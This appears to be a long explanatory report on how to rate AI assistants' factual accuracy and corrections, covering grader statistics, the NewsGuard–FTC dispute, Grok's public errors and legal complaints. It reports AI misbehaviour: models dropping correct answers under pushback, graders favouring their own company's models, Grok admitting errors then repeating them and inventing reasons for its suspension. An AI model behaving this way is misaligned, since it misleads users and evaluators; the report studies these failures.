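Forum AI's judges ended up agreeing with the experts 86 percent of the time. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because if about 30 percent of answers contain a factual error, as NewsBench found, a judge that passed every answer would be correct 70 percent of the time. If the 86 percent applies to these verdicts, the judges disagreed with the experts on about 14 answers in 100. The experts could then have found errors in anywhere from 16 percent of answers, if all the disagreements were false alarms by the judges, to 44 percent, if they were all errors the judges missed.

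Forum AI's announcement also gives one combined figure for accuracy, political neutrality and source quality. Judges could be better at checking a date than at recognising a partisan tone, or the reverse. If the company measured agreement on the same answers it used for tuning, the judges would probably do worse on new ones.

DeepFact-Eval, a newer grader, reached 83.4 percent accuracy on its developers' own test, compared with 69.1 percent for an earlier research system and 58.5 percent for the best traditional fact-checking system they tried. It used GPT-4.1, an old model, so it might do better with a current one.

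Research on news articles suggests which tasks models can take over. Bianchi, Pinelli and Petrocchi had a model and three experts assess 352 Italian articles on six criteria of reliability, and report good agreement between them. Santa Clara University's *Detecting journalistic sourcing at scale* tested 13 models, of which only two reached 80 percent accuracy at listing a story's sourced statements. None exceeded 56 percent at identifying why the story included a source. Although these models are also dated, the pattern makes sense because a story names its sources but usually doesn't explain why it quotes them. Verdicts about implied or causal claims probably need more human checking than verdicts about names and dates.

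### People and models compared

Professional fact-checkers can trace claims on almost any subject, but they are slow. At five minutes per claim, one person would need about two working weeks to check 1,000 claims. Subject experts know which sources to trust in their field and may notice errors that general fact-checkers would miss, but they are expensive, and a test that covers dozens of topics needs many of them. A model can grade thousands of answers in a day at a small fraction of the cost.

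In the claim-checking studies described earlier, people agreed with each other on roughly four claims in five. That figure isn't directly comparable with Forum AI's 86 percent, because the tasks differed. But a model can't be expected to match human verdicts much more often than people match each other.

The most practical arrangement is for a model to grade everything, fact-checkers to regrade a random sample, and experts to settle the cases where the fact-checkers disagree. The sample must include claims that the model passed, because otherwise the rater would find the model's false alarms but not the errors it missed.

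### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A rater that knows how often its grader is wrong can correct the published error rate. It needs the grader's *sensitivity*, which is the share of false claims that the grader marks as false, and its *specificity*, which is the share of true claims that it passes. The claims marked as false include real errors and true claims that the grader wrongly rejected:

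observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader marks 12 percent of an assistant's claims as false, with a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the actual share of false claims is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07 / 0.80, which is 8.75 percent. In 10,000 claims, the grader would correctly mark 744 of the 875 false ones and wrongly mark 456 true ones, so more than a third of the claims it marked as false would be true.

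The result depends heavily on specificity, because most claims are true. The same observed rate would imply a true rate of 11.0 percent if specificity were 97 percent, but only 6.4 percent if it were 93 percent. People would have to check about 460 true claims to measure specificity to within 2 points, and about 200 false claims to measure sensitivity to within 5 points. The rater might have to go through 2,200 randomly chosen claims to find 200 false ones.

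Rating very accurate assistants requires a better grader. If 1 percent of an assistant's claims were false, this grader would mark 5.8 percent as false, and about 85 percent of the claims it marked would be true.

If the grader is equally accurate for every assistant, its mistakes shrink the measured gaps between them but don't change their order. In the example, a real difference of 5 points would appear as 4. The order can change if the grader treats some assistants differently, for instance by favouring models from its own company. Models asked to pick the better of two texts have tended to prefer the one they wrote. A grader may also have learned the same falsehoods as a related model, though this matters less if the grader has to look up evidence.

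Suppose two assistants, one related to the grader and one unrelated, each get 10 percent of their claims wrong. If the grader catches 85 percent of the unrelated assistant's false claims but only 75 percent of the related one's, and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the true claims from both, it will report error rates of 13 percent for the unrelated assistant and 12 percent for the related one. If it instead catches 85 percent of the false claims from both, but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the unrelated assistant's true claims and 2 percent of the related one's, it will report 13 and 10.3 percent. Bias in grading true claims distorts the comparison more here because there are nine times as many true claims as false ones.

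To detect this, the rater should remove the assistants' names, have people grade a sample of answers from each, and calculate the grading model's sensitivity and specificity separately for every assistant. The rater could also repeat the grading with a model from another company. Jackson and colleagues chose a Gemini model to grade AA-Omniscience because it matched human grading better than three alternatives, and Gemini models have since taken the lead on that test. Their lead isn't evidence of bias, since comparing a short answer with a key leaves little room for favouritism, but checking with a second grader would take little effort.

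### How many claims are enough

Even with a perfect grader, chance limits what a score can show. If an assistant makes errors at a rate p and the rater checks n independent claims, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 1,000 claims and an error rate of 10 percent, the margin of error is 1.9 points either way. A true rate of 10 percent could easily be measured as 9 or 11 percent.

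Comparing two assistants takes more claims than rating one, because chance affects both scores. A rater needs about 3,800 claims per assistant to have an 80 percent chance of telling an error rate of 10 percent from one of 12, at the usual 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists. Asking both assistants the same questions usually lowers this number, because neither gets an easier set. But a table of ten assistants contains 45 pairs, so at a 5 percent risk for each pair, about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten assistants were equally accurate.

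These calculations assume that the claims are independent. Claims from the same answer usually aren't, because errors tend to cluster, as in the earlier example of the outdated prime minister. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of claims per answer and r measures how similar claims from the same answer are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With 20 claims per answer and an r of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The 1,000 claims are then worth only about 345 independent ones, and the margin grows from 1.9 to 3.2 points. Checking five claims in each of 200 answers would be better than checking 20 in each of 50, because the divisor would fall to 1.4.

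The same reasoning applies to Full Fact's 22 questions, because asking them again every day doesn't add new ones. If an assistant got two wrong every day, its error rate on this set would be 9 percent. Even if the 22 were a random sample of all questions, which they aren't, the rate for all questions could plausibly be from 3 to 28 percent.

Repeating a test shows how much its scores vary from run to run, whereas enlarging it reduces the error that comes from the choice of questions. When Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on several models, the scores barely changed. But a different set of 6,000 questions of the same kind could still have moved Claude 4.1 Opus's net score of 4.8 by about 2 points in either direction.

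### When the truth is in dispute

Grading also depends on each claim having a correct verdict. When competent people disagree after seeing the same evidence, a rater can leave the claim out or follow one of Forethought's two suggestions, but each option has a drawback.

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the claim out of the score | Assistants can be careless about disputed subjects, and interested parties can avoid scrutiny by starting a dispute |
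| Mark it as contested, and grade how well the assistant describes the disagreement | Someone must decide which views deserve a mention, and a fringe view may get too much space |
| Let users choose which sources to trust | Each assistant has many scores, and its maker can advertise the best one |

A rater can limit the harm from leaving claims out by requiring evidence that people who know the subject really disagree about them. A politician's denial of an official figure shouldn't be enough to exclude a claim.

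When a claim is marked as contested, the rater can test whether an assistant treats both sides alike without deciding who is right. NewsBench gave assistants two opposing statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without taking a side.

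Paired questions like these are more convincing than an overall count of biased answers, which depends on where the expert judges place the political centre. Forum AI reports that when ChatGPT failed to be neutral, it leaned left about 16 times as often as right, while Grok leaned right four times as often as left. A reader who thinks the judges lean one way has little reason to accept those ratios.

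Letting users choose which sources to trust is most useful as a test of the rating. The rater could calculate scores under two or three published lists of trusted sources and see whether the ranking changes. If it doesn't, the disagreement over sources matters little for comparing the assistants. For the main score, leaving out disputed claims still seems best, as long as the rater publishes how many it removed and separately grades how the assistants handle such claims.

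### Who should do the rating

Every likely rater has some interest in the result:

| Rater | Advantage | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees real conversations and knows the exact version | Sells the product it is rating |
| Commercial rater | Can pay for frequent tests from its sales | May sell to developers, or sell a remedy for the faults it finds |
| Charity | Doesn't need to sell assistants or ratings | Depends on donors, and often has less money |
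| Public body | May have steady funding and legal power to demand data | Answers to politicians, who care what assistants say about them |

Forum AI sells AI judges trained by experts. Its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* presents them as the solution to unreliable political answers, so a report of many bad answers also advertises the product. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't easily repeat the grading because the judges are proprietary. Full Fact intends its benchmark to be auditable, so readers should be able to check its verdicts without trusting its motives.

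NewsGuard has a different conflict of interest, because it tests chatbots for false claims and also sells its ratings of news sources to AI companies. Those ratings have led to a long dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

### NewsGuard and the FTC

NewsGuard's journalists score news outlets from 0 to 100 on nine published criteria. Advertisers use the scores to avoid unreliable websites, so a low score can cost an outlet money. The conservative broadcaster Newsmax got 20. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill was a Democratic donor who had started the company to deprive conservative media of advertising (*A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood*, WTOP News, 2026).

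NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that the left has accused it of bias too, including in a defamation suit by the left-wing website Consortium News, which a court dismissed. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* reports that NewsGuard gives Fox News 69.5 and the liberal channel MS NOW 49.5, while the conservative *National Review* gets 92.5 and CNN gets 80. These scores are evidence against a simple party preference, but four outlets are too few to rule out a smaller bias across thousands.

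In May 2025, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including its methods, communications and customers. The FTC was investigating whether advertising agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain outlets, and whether they had used lists like NewsGuard's to do so. In September, it allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge on a condition that, according to NewsGuard, effectively stopped Omnicom from using its ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the condition a "blacklist" and the demand for records retaliation for its journalism (NewsGuard, 2026). It had already handed over more than 41,000 pages, and said its legal costs exceeded 28 percent of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

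The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected this in March 2026 in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He pointed out that the agency had sent 17 such demands, some of them to organisations that don't rate news, and argued that legal costs are part of any investigation. He added that NewsGuard hadn't claimed to have changed anything it published. NewsGuard cites his earlier statements as evidence of hostility, including a 2024 post accusing it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts". Ferguson replied that he had only been describing possible antitrust violations. A federal judge blocked a similar demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding signs of retaliation, and the FTC appealed.

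The FTC then settled with three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, in April. It alleged that they had agreed on common standards for excluding "misinformation", leaving advertisers unable to choose between competing policies. *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026) reports that the settlement stops the groups from steering advertising by judgements of accuracy or journalistic standards unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. The FTC said the settlement resolved its concerns, and it dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records. NewsGuard said the settlement made things worse by closing off more of its market.

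Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the FTC's measures while the case continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and another advertising agency, Havas, agreed to similar terms with the FTC. *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer on 6 October 2026 about what harm the FTC had caused.

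Whether NewsGuard is biased is a separate question from whether the government may act against it. *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board wrote that media raters typically lean left, but that the First Amendment protects NewsGuard's right to publish its judgements. The FTC could act against NewsGuard without ordering it to change a score, by restricting how potential customers used the scores. A rating of AI assistants that depended on a few large buyers would be vulnerable in the same way, however accurate it was. Those buyers would be safer deciding separately how to use the rating, since an agreement to avoid low-scoring assistants could bring a similar accusation of collusion.

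## What counts as a public correction

Admitting an error in public doesn't stop an assistant from repeating it. In the summer of 2025, Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly admitted a mistake about a news photograph and made it again the next day. A company can also fix an error without telling the people who believed it.

### What a correction has to include

A public correction is an acknowledgement that a claim was false, with the right answer, in a place where people other than the original user can see it. For the Everest answer, the company could publish a notice dated 5 March: "On 3 March, our assistant told some users that climbers first reached the summit of Everest in 1952. The correct year is 1953." Repeating the false claim helps people recognise the answer they were given, and the dates let a rater check how long the company took to correct it.

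Four other things can make an error look corrected:

- *A retraction in one conversation.* The user objects, and the assistant agrees that the year was 1953. Nobody else learns of this. The model itself doesn't change during a conversation, so the next person to ask may be told 1952 again.
- *A silent fix.* A later version of the assistant gives the right year, but people who heard the wrong one never find out.
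- *A better web.* The assistant finds a newly published page with the right year. It may go back to 1952 if search is off or if it finds a different page.
- *A rebuttal by someone else.* A fact-checker publishes an article about the error. Readers of the article learn the truth, but the company has admitted nothing and the assistant may carry on as before.

The acknowledgement should come from the company, because an assistant's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. When X suspended Grok's account in August 2025, Grok's replies to users attributed the suspension to its statements about genocide in Gaza. Prothom Alo's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports Musk's reply that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason for it. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, but he was right that a model can produce an explanation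 without any information about the cause.

A correction also has to be recognisable. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a study in which 300 online workers sometimes mistook a model's disagreement with a false statement for agreement or neutrality. Models often surround their disagreement with hedges and friendly phrases. The study was about users' mistakes, but a model could obscure its own in the same way. "Good point, the Swiss came very close in 1952, and the British succeeded a year later" contains the right year, but a reader might not notice that the model's earlier answer was wrong.

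### Who could be told

A newspaper can put a correction where its readers are likely to look, but it doesn't know exactly who read the original article. An assistant has no shared page to correct, but the company that runs it often stores the conversations. The company may therefore be able to find the people who received a false claim and show them a notice the next time they open the app.

Notifying affected users directly would be the most useful kind of correction for someone who had been given a wrong voting deadline. But it would reduce privacy, because the company would have to search private conversations. The search would miss some versions of the error and wrongly flag some correct answers, and a notice about a medical question could embarrass someone who shares a phone. A sensible compromise might be to notify users directly about errors that could do serious harm, if they have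 agreed to this, and to list the rest on a public page.

Corrections need a public page because false answers spread beyond the people who asked for them. When Grok gave a wrong origin for a photograph from Gaza, people copied its answer to Facebook, where a notice inside Grok could not have reached those who read it. A page with a fixed address would at least give fact-checkers something to link to.

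### Withdrawing wrong answers and right ones

Most errors will never get a public notice, so a retraction is often the only correction a user can expect. A rater should challenge both wrong and right claims and measure the share of each that the assistant withdraws, which should be high for wrong claims and low for right ones. Evans and colleagues proposed a test that challenges only false answers, so an assistant that withdraws every claim when challenged would get a perfect score.

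Suppose an assistant answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. When users challenge every answer, it withdraws 90 percent of its wrong answers and 30 percent of its right ones. It replaces 60 percent of the withdrawn wrong answers with right ones. It keeps 560 right answers and gains 108 (200 × 0.9 × 0.6), for a total of 668. The challenges lower its accuracy from 80 to about 67 percent, even though it is three times as likely to withdraw a wrong answer as a right one.

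The harm this does depends on what the assistant says instead. After the challenge, 20 of the original wrong answers remain, and another 312 answers have been withdrawn without a correct replacement. If the assistant replaces all 312 with false claims, its net score falls from 60 to 34. If it says it doesn't know, its net score rises to 65, because it has replaced many wrong answers with admissions of ignorance. Raters should therefore record the replacement as well as the withdrawal.

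Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a general rule for when a challenge helps. Let a be the assistant's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that it changes to right ones, and k the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak

A challenge helps only if the assistant's accuracy, a, is less than c / (c + k). In the example, c is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and k is 0.30 (counting every abandoned right answer as lost), so the threshold is about 64 percent.

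Real users don't challenge answers at random. If their doubts were well founded enough that only half of the answers they challenged were right, the same assistant would improve from 50 to 62 percent on those answers. But people's doubts may not be very reliable. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify. Grok rated 51 percent of the 19,042 posts it called true or false as true. These were other people's posts, and the verdicts were Grok's own, but they suggest that people question true claims about as often as false ones.

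Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and ARC (school science questions), then told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without giving a reason. The result depended heavily on whether the model could write up to 96 or up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) before its final answer.

| Model, test and reply | Accuracy before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
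|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, short | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, long | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU, short | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU, long | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC, long | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

The two smallest changes, −1.2 and −1.3 points, could be due to chance. The others show that a test with clipped replies can make a model look worse at reconsidering than it is. But multiple-choice questions probably make models look better at it than they are, because a model that drops a wrong answer has only three options left and will often pick the right one by luck.

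*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for questions that models answer in their own words. When challenged without any argument, models gave up right answers but didn't correct wrong ones. This may be because extra reasoning can fix a mistake in working out an exam answer but can't supply a fact the model never learned. If so, this result is the better guide to most factual claims that a public rating would cover.

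How often models change their answers when challenged varies widely. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which chat models dropped a right answer on 10 to 80 percent of questions, depending on the model and the wording of the challenge. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, while confidently stating something false changed 15 to 34 percent.

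The type of question may matter even more. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) analysed 103,939 replies from eight models and found that the task explained far more of the variation than the user's tactics did. On hard puzzles, two models adopted the user's wrong answer in 19 and 12.5 percent of cases, but never did so when set to reason as much as possible. A single score for giving way would therefore mean little. A rater could report separate results for a bare challenge, a false counterclaim and real evidence, since real evidence should change an assistant's answer.

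### Admitting a mistake without being asked

Withdrawing an error before anyone objects would be better still. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested how often models do this when they know enough to catch the error. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", but say in a separate conversation that she was born elsewhere. Yang and Jia collected such errors, then had each model continue from its wrong answer to see whether it would take the answer back.

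Across two sets of questions, the three models withdrew only 1.5 to 26 percent of these errors. They were usually right to withdraw an answer, since 77 to 99 percent of the withdrawn answers were wrong.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when the model was treating a statement as true. The probe predicted poorly whether an answer was correct, but predicted well whether the model would retract it. When they altered the internal activity to push it towards "false", the models withdrew more than 70 percent of their answers, including correct ones, and when they pushed it towards "true", the models withdrew almost none. The models seem to have failed to retract wrong answers because, while answering, they treated those answers as correct, despite having the facts that contradicted them.

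After training, Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 85 percent of its wrong answers on questions like those used in training, up from 26 percent. The published precision figures imply that it also withdrew about 24 percent of its right answers, up from about 3 percent. A developer who reported only the first change would be hiding a serious side effect. Yang and Jia tested small models from 2024 and left out reasoning models, which often check and revise their answers as they go, so current assistants may do much better.

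### Grok's corrections on X

Conversations with most assistants are private, but X users can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in public, so anyone can see its errors, the objections and any retraction, along with their dates.

In July 2025, newspapers around the world printed an Associated Press photograph of a girl in Gaza pleading for food. Grok identified her as a Yazidi girl fleeing Islamic State in Iraq in 2014. Dirga (2025) traced Grok's later posts in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. After users objected, Grok posted at 2.59 am on 28 July that the photograph was genuine and named the photographer, place and date. At 9.18 am on 29 July, about 30 hours later, it again claimed that the girl was a Yazidi in Iraq.

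Something similar happened a few days later with an Agence France-Presse photograph of a starving nine-year-old in Gaza City. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Grok identified the photograph as taken in Yemen in 2018. When users challenged the answer, Grok first replied that it didn't spread fake news, then admitted the error, but gave the same wrong answer the next day. Meanwhile, people accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. Grok's admission was a public correction in the narrow sense, but it didn't change Grok's later answers or undo the accusation.

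The pattern continued in December 2025, after the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Grok credited "Edward Crabtree" with tackling a gunman, but the man who did it was called Ahmed. Information Age found that Grok's replies improved after many users had corrected it, though it still sometimes gave the false name. When Information Age asked xAI for an explanation, xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

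Corrections in Grok's replies probably reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. Grok typically answered within three minutes, but the median reply was shown only 44 times and got no likes, reposts or replies. A false answer can reach many more people if users copy it elsewhere, as they did with the Gaza photographs, and there is no reason to expect the retraction to reach the same people.

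X also has Community Notes, which volunteers write about misleading posts. A note appears under a post once volunteers who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. Among the posts that Bobek and colleagues studied, the first note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. Few posts get a visible note. Wack and Warren found one on only 968 of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in early 2026, or about one note for every 30 Grok answers.

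Community Notes is also badly suited to correcting errors like those about Gaza, where the post was right and Grok was wrong, because X displays notes that call a post misleading but not notes that confirm it. Volunteers wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's data, and X showed readers none of them. A volunteer could instead attach a note to Grok's own reply, but of 5,384 replies that users had questioned, only one had a visible note.

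Where a note does appear, it can improve Grok's answers. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a fake video of a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv got 6.8 million views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined 312 replies in which Grok assessed the video. Before a note appeared, Grok said in 31 percent of the replies that the video showed real damage at the airport, and it sometimes confirmed and denied this within the same minute. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of when it was first seen, and did so 67 times, but still called the video real in some later replies. Grok was citing a rebuttal by others rather than a correction by xAI.

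### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact began a trial in February 2026 that tested this effect on ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. For each false claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a member of the public might ask. Full Fact put the question to the models through their programming interfaces, then asked about the claim again after publishing its article on it.

Full Fact lists 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 of them from before publication. Each entry covers one claim, and some involve several models. In one, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of an aeroplane window. In another, Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

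The other six are from after publication. In five of them, a model repeated its original error, such as Grok's claim that a fake picture showed a real human chain around an Iranian power plant. In the sixth, Grok made a new error. It had originally invented a remark by Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check appeared, it dropped the remark but claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

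In other cases, the assistants did improve. Every model that had been wrong about the aeroplane window gave the right answer after the article came out, and several answers on other claims cited Full Fact's work. These answers improved because correct information had appeared on the web. The developers may have done nothing, and someone who asked before the article appeared would never learn that the answer had changed.

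The trial can't show how much of the improvement was due to the articles. An assistant that gave a false answer 31 percent of the time, as Grok did about the airport, would give a different answer 69 percent of the time when asked once more, even if nothing had changed. To separate the effect of an article from chance, Full Fact would need to ask each question many times before and after publication. It would also need a comparison group of false claims whose fact-checks it held back for a few days, though delaying a useful article for an experiment may be hard to justify. The published results also don't include when the reporters asked again, so readers can't work out how long corrections took.

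OpenAI objected that Full Fact hadn't tested the ordinary ChatGPT app and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it about the errors. By then Gemini could have found fact-checks that didn't exist earlier, so the check doesn't show what results the website would have given when the reporters first asked.

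Assistants can draw on a rebuttal only if they can find it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the war that began in February 2026, Grok cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, 560 times in 17 languages in about 40 days. ASL19, which publishes Factnameh's work, also cites a global survey in which 15 percent of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 23 percent didn't know whether they did. Some may have good reasons to block them, such as wanting payment, but an assistant that can't read a fact-check is less likely to stop repeating the error.

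### Measuring corrections

Four measures cover most of what a rater would want to know:

- *share corrected*: the share of confirmed errors that the assistant has stopped repeating;
- *time to correction*: the time from the confirmation of an error until the assistant stops repeating it;
- *relapse rate*: the share of corrected errors that later return;
- *reach*: the share of people who received the false claim who have also received the correction.

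The first three concern the assistant's answers, so a fix that the company doesn't announce gets full credit. A rater should separately publish the share of errors that the company has openly acknowledged.

Time to correction is easy to calculate misleadingly. Imagine that a rater confirms 40 errors and follows them up:

| Time since confirmation | Errors fixed so far | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
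| 1 day | 10 | 25% |
| 1 week | 22 | 55% |
| 1 month | 30 | 75% |
| Any later date | 30 | 75% |

If each fix came at the end of its period, the 30 fixed errors took (10 × 1 + 12 × 7 + 8 × 30) / 30, or about 11 days on average. That average leaves out the ten errors the company never fixed. A worse company could fix the ten easiest errors in a day, ignore the other 30 and report an average of one day. The shares of all 40 errors fixed within a day, a week and a month are much harder to manipulate, because they also count the unfixed errors. The median time to correction for all 40 errors also works, and it is a week or less because more than half were fixed within a week.

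The figure for errors fixed within a month should include only errors that the rater confirmed at least a month ago, because a more recent error may still be fixed in time.

The rater also has to decide when an assistant has stopped repeating an error. If the assistant still gives the false answer one time in ten, a single test will miss the problem 90 percent of the time. With 30 independent tests, the chance falls to 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The tests should use different wordings, with search on and off, because 30 copies of the same question may all get the same answer. Repeating them after each new version of the assistant, and at fixed intervals in between, would catch relapses like Grok's.

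Correction time is measured from when an error is confirmed, so a company could improve its time by disputing errors for as long as possible. The rater should therefore decide whether something is an error, after giving the company a short fixed period to reply. Some errors will be hard to confirm. Wack and Warren cite a study of 188 posts on X in which three professional fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59 percent of the time, hardly more often than Grok agreed with them. A rater could begin with errors that are hard to dispute, such as those in dates, deadlines and quotations.

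Reach, the share of people given a false answer who see the correction, is the hardest to measure from outside. If 20,000 people received a wrong deadline and 12,000 of them saw a notice in the app, the reach was 60 percent. A public page with 3,000 visitors would reach at most 15 percent, and probably much less, since many visitors would be journalists or people who had never seen the error. Only the company can count the people who received the false answer, so outsiders can't calculate reach from page visits alone, even if the company publishes them.

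### What the law can require

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. It also gives people the right to demand that false information about them be corrected, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has used the law against OpenAI twice.

The better-known case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, citing the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d). It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model.

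By then, ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story. noyb attributed the change to an update that made ChatGPT search the web when asked about a person, and OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version it had since improved, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The change may have solved the immediate problem, but anyone else who might have seen the accusation wouldn't learn from it that the accusation was false. The change also made the error harder to investigate. The Decoder tried to reproduce the answer with ChatGPT and four other assistants and couldn't. It added that without the full chat history, nobody could rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts had influenced the answer.

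Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since taken the lead on the complaint. The last step in noyb's case log is from June 2025, and the case was still pending in about November 2026, 20 months after it began.

noyb's earlier complaint, from April 2024, concerned inaccurate data in ChatGPT and the difficulty of getting access to it. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that it also moved from Austria to Ireland, and was pending in late 2025. An older case in Poland began in August 2023, when the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about errors in a biography that ChatGPT had written of him. CPO Magazine reports that OpenAI had refused to correct them, and that the Polish investigation was still open when noyb brought its Austrian complaint. Compared with these timescales, even a month is a fast correction.

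A ruling for the complainants would not apply to most errors, because the GDPR covers only information about people. It gives nobody a right to have a wrong voting deadline or drug dose corrected. But a rating could borrow from Article 19, which requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under a similar rule for assistants, a company would have to notify the users who had received the false claim, although it could argue that finding them all would take too much effort.

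Defamation law is another route, but it is designed to compensate the person harmed, not to inform the people misled. It is also poorly suited to answers that only one person reads. In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a suit by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. A false answer could do more damage if the user believed it, but the person it describes may never hear about it.

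### Newspapers and public registers

Newspapers have long corrected their errors in public, and their usual form is a good model for AI companies. They publish a dated notice that identifies the article, states the error and gives the right information. Online, the notice can appear on the article itself, where later readers will see it.

In a 2007 study, the journalism researcher Scott Maier found that American newspapers corrected only a small fraction of their factual errors. He asked people cited in the articles to point out mistakes, instead of relying on the newspapers' own lists of corrections. An AI company's list could also leave out most errors. If it had ten entries, the assistant might have made ten errors, or it might have made ten thousand and the company acknowledged ten. The list is informative only when a rater compares it with errors that someone else has found.

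A company could publish its corrections in a searchable register. Each entry would give the false claim, the right answer with a source, the versions of the assistant affected, and the dates on which the company learned of the error, acknowledged it and fixed it. It would also state roughly how many users received the claim, how many the company notified, and whether the error recurred. Entries about private individuals would need different treatment, because a notice that "our assistant wrongly called this man a murderer" could spread the accusation to people who had never heard it. The company could describe such errors without naming the person, unless that person wanted their name cleared in public.

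Outsiders already publish parts of such a record. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation and Antisemitic Content* (2025), from its monitor of AI incidents, includes press reports of Grok's mistake about the Gaza photograph. The news site Indicator runs a public dashboard of the posts that users most often ask Grok to check. It shows Grok's typical verdict on each post and whether volunteers have proposed or attached a note. Full Fact groups the errors from its trial by model. These records can show that an assistant was wrong and sometimes that it later improved, but the company would have to say how many people were affected and why the error stopped.

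## How a track record becomes a reputation, and how it can be gamed

A public register of errors won't make assistants more reliable if nobody consults it. The argument that a track record will improve them rests on four premises:

1. People who choose assistants see the record.
2. They understand it and choose by it.
3. Developers lose enough from a bad record to act.
4. Acting means making the assistant more reliable, not just raising its score.

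Ratings of AI assistants are too new to test every premise, but older ratings of restaurants, surgeons and online sellers provide some evidence on each.

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show viewers unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had scored the county's restaurants for years, but customers didn't see the results. From January 1998, inspectors issued a grade card after each inspection, and by the end of the year local rules required most restaurants to display theirs in the window.

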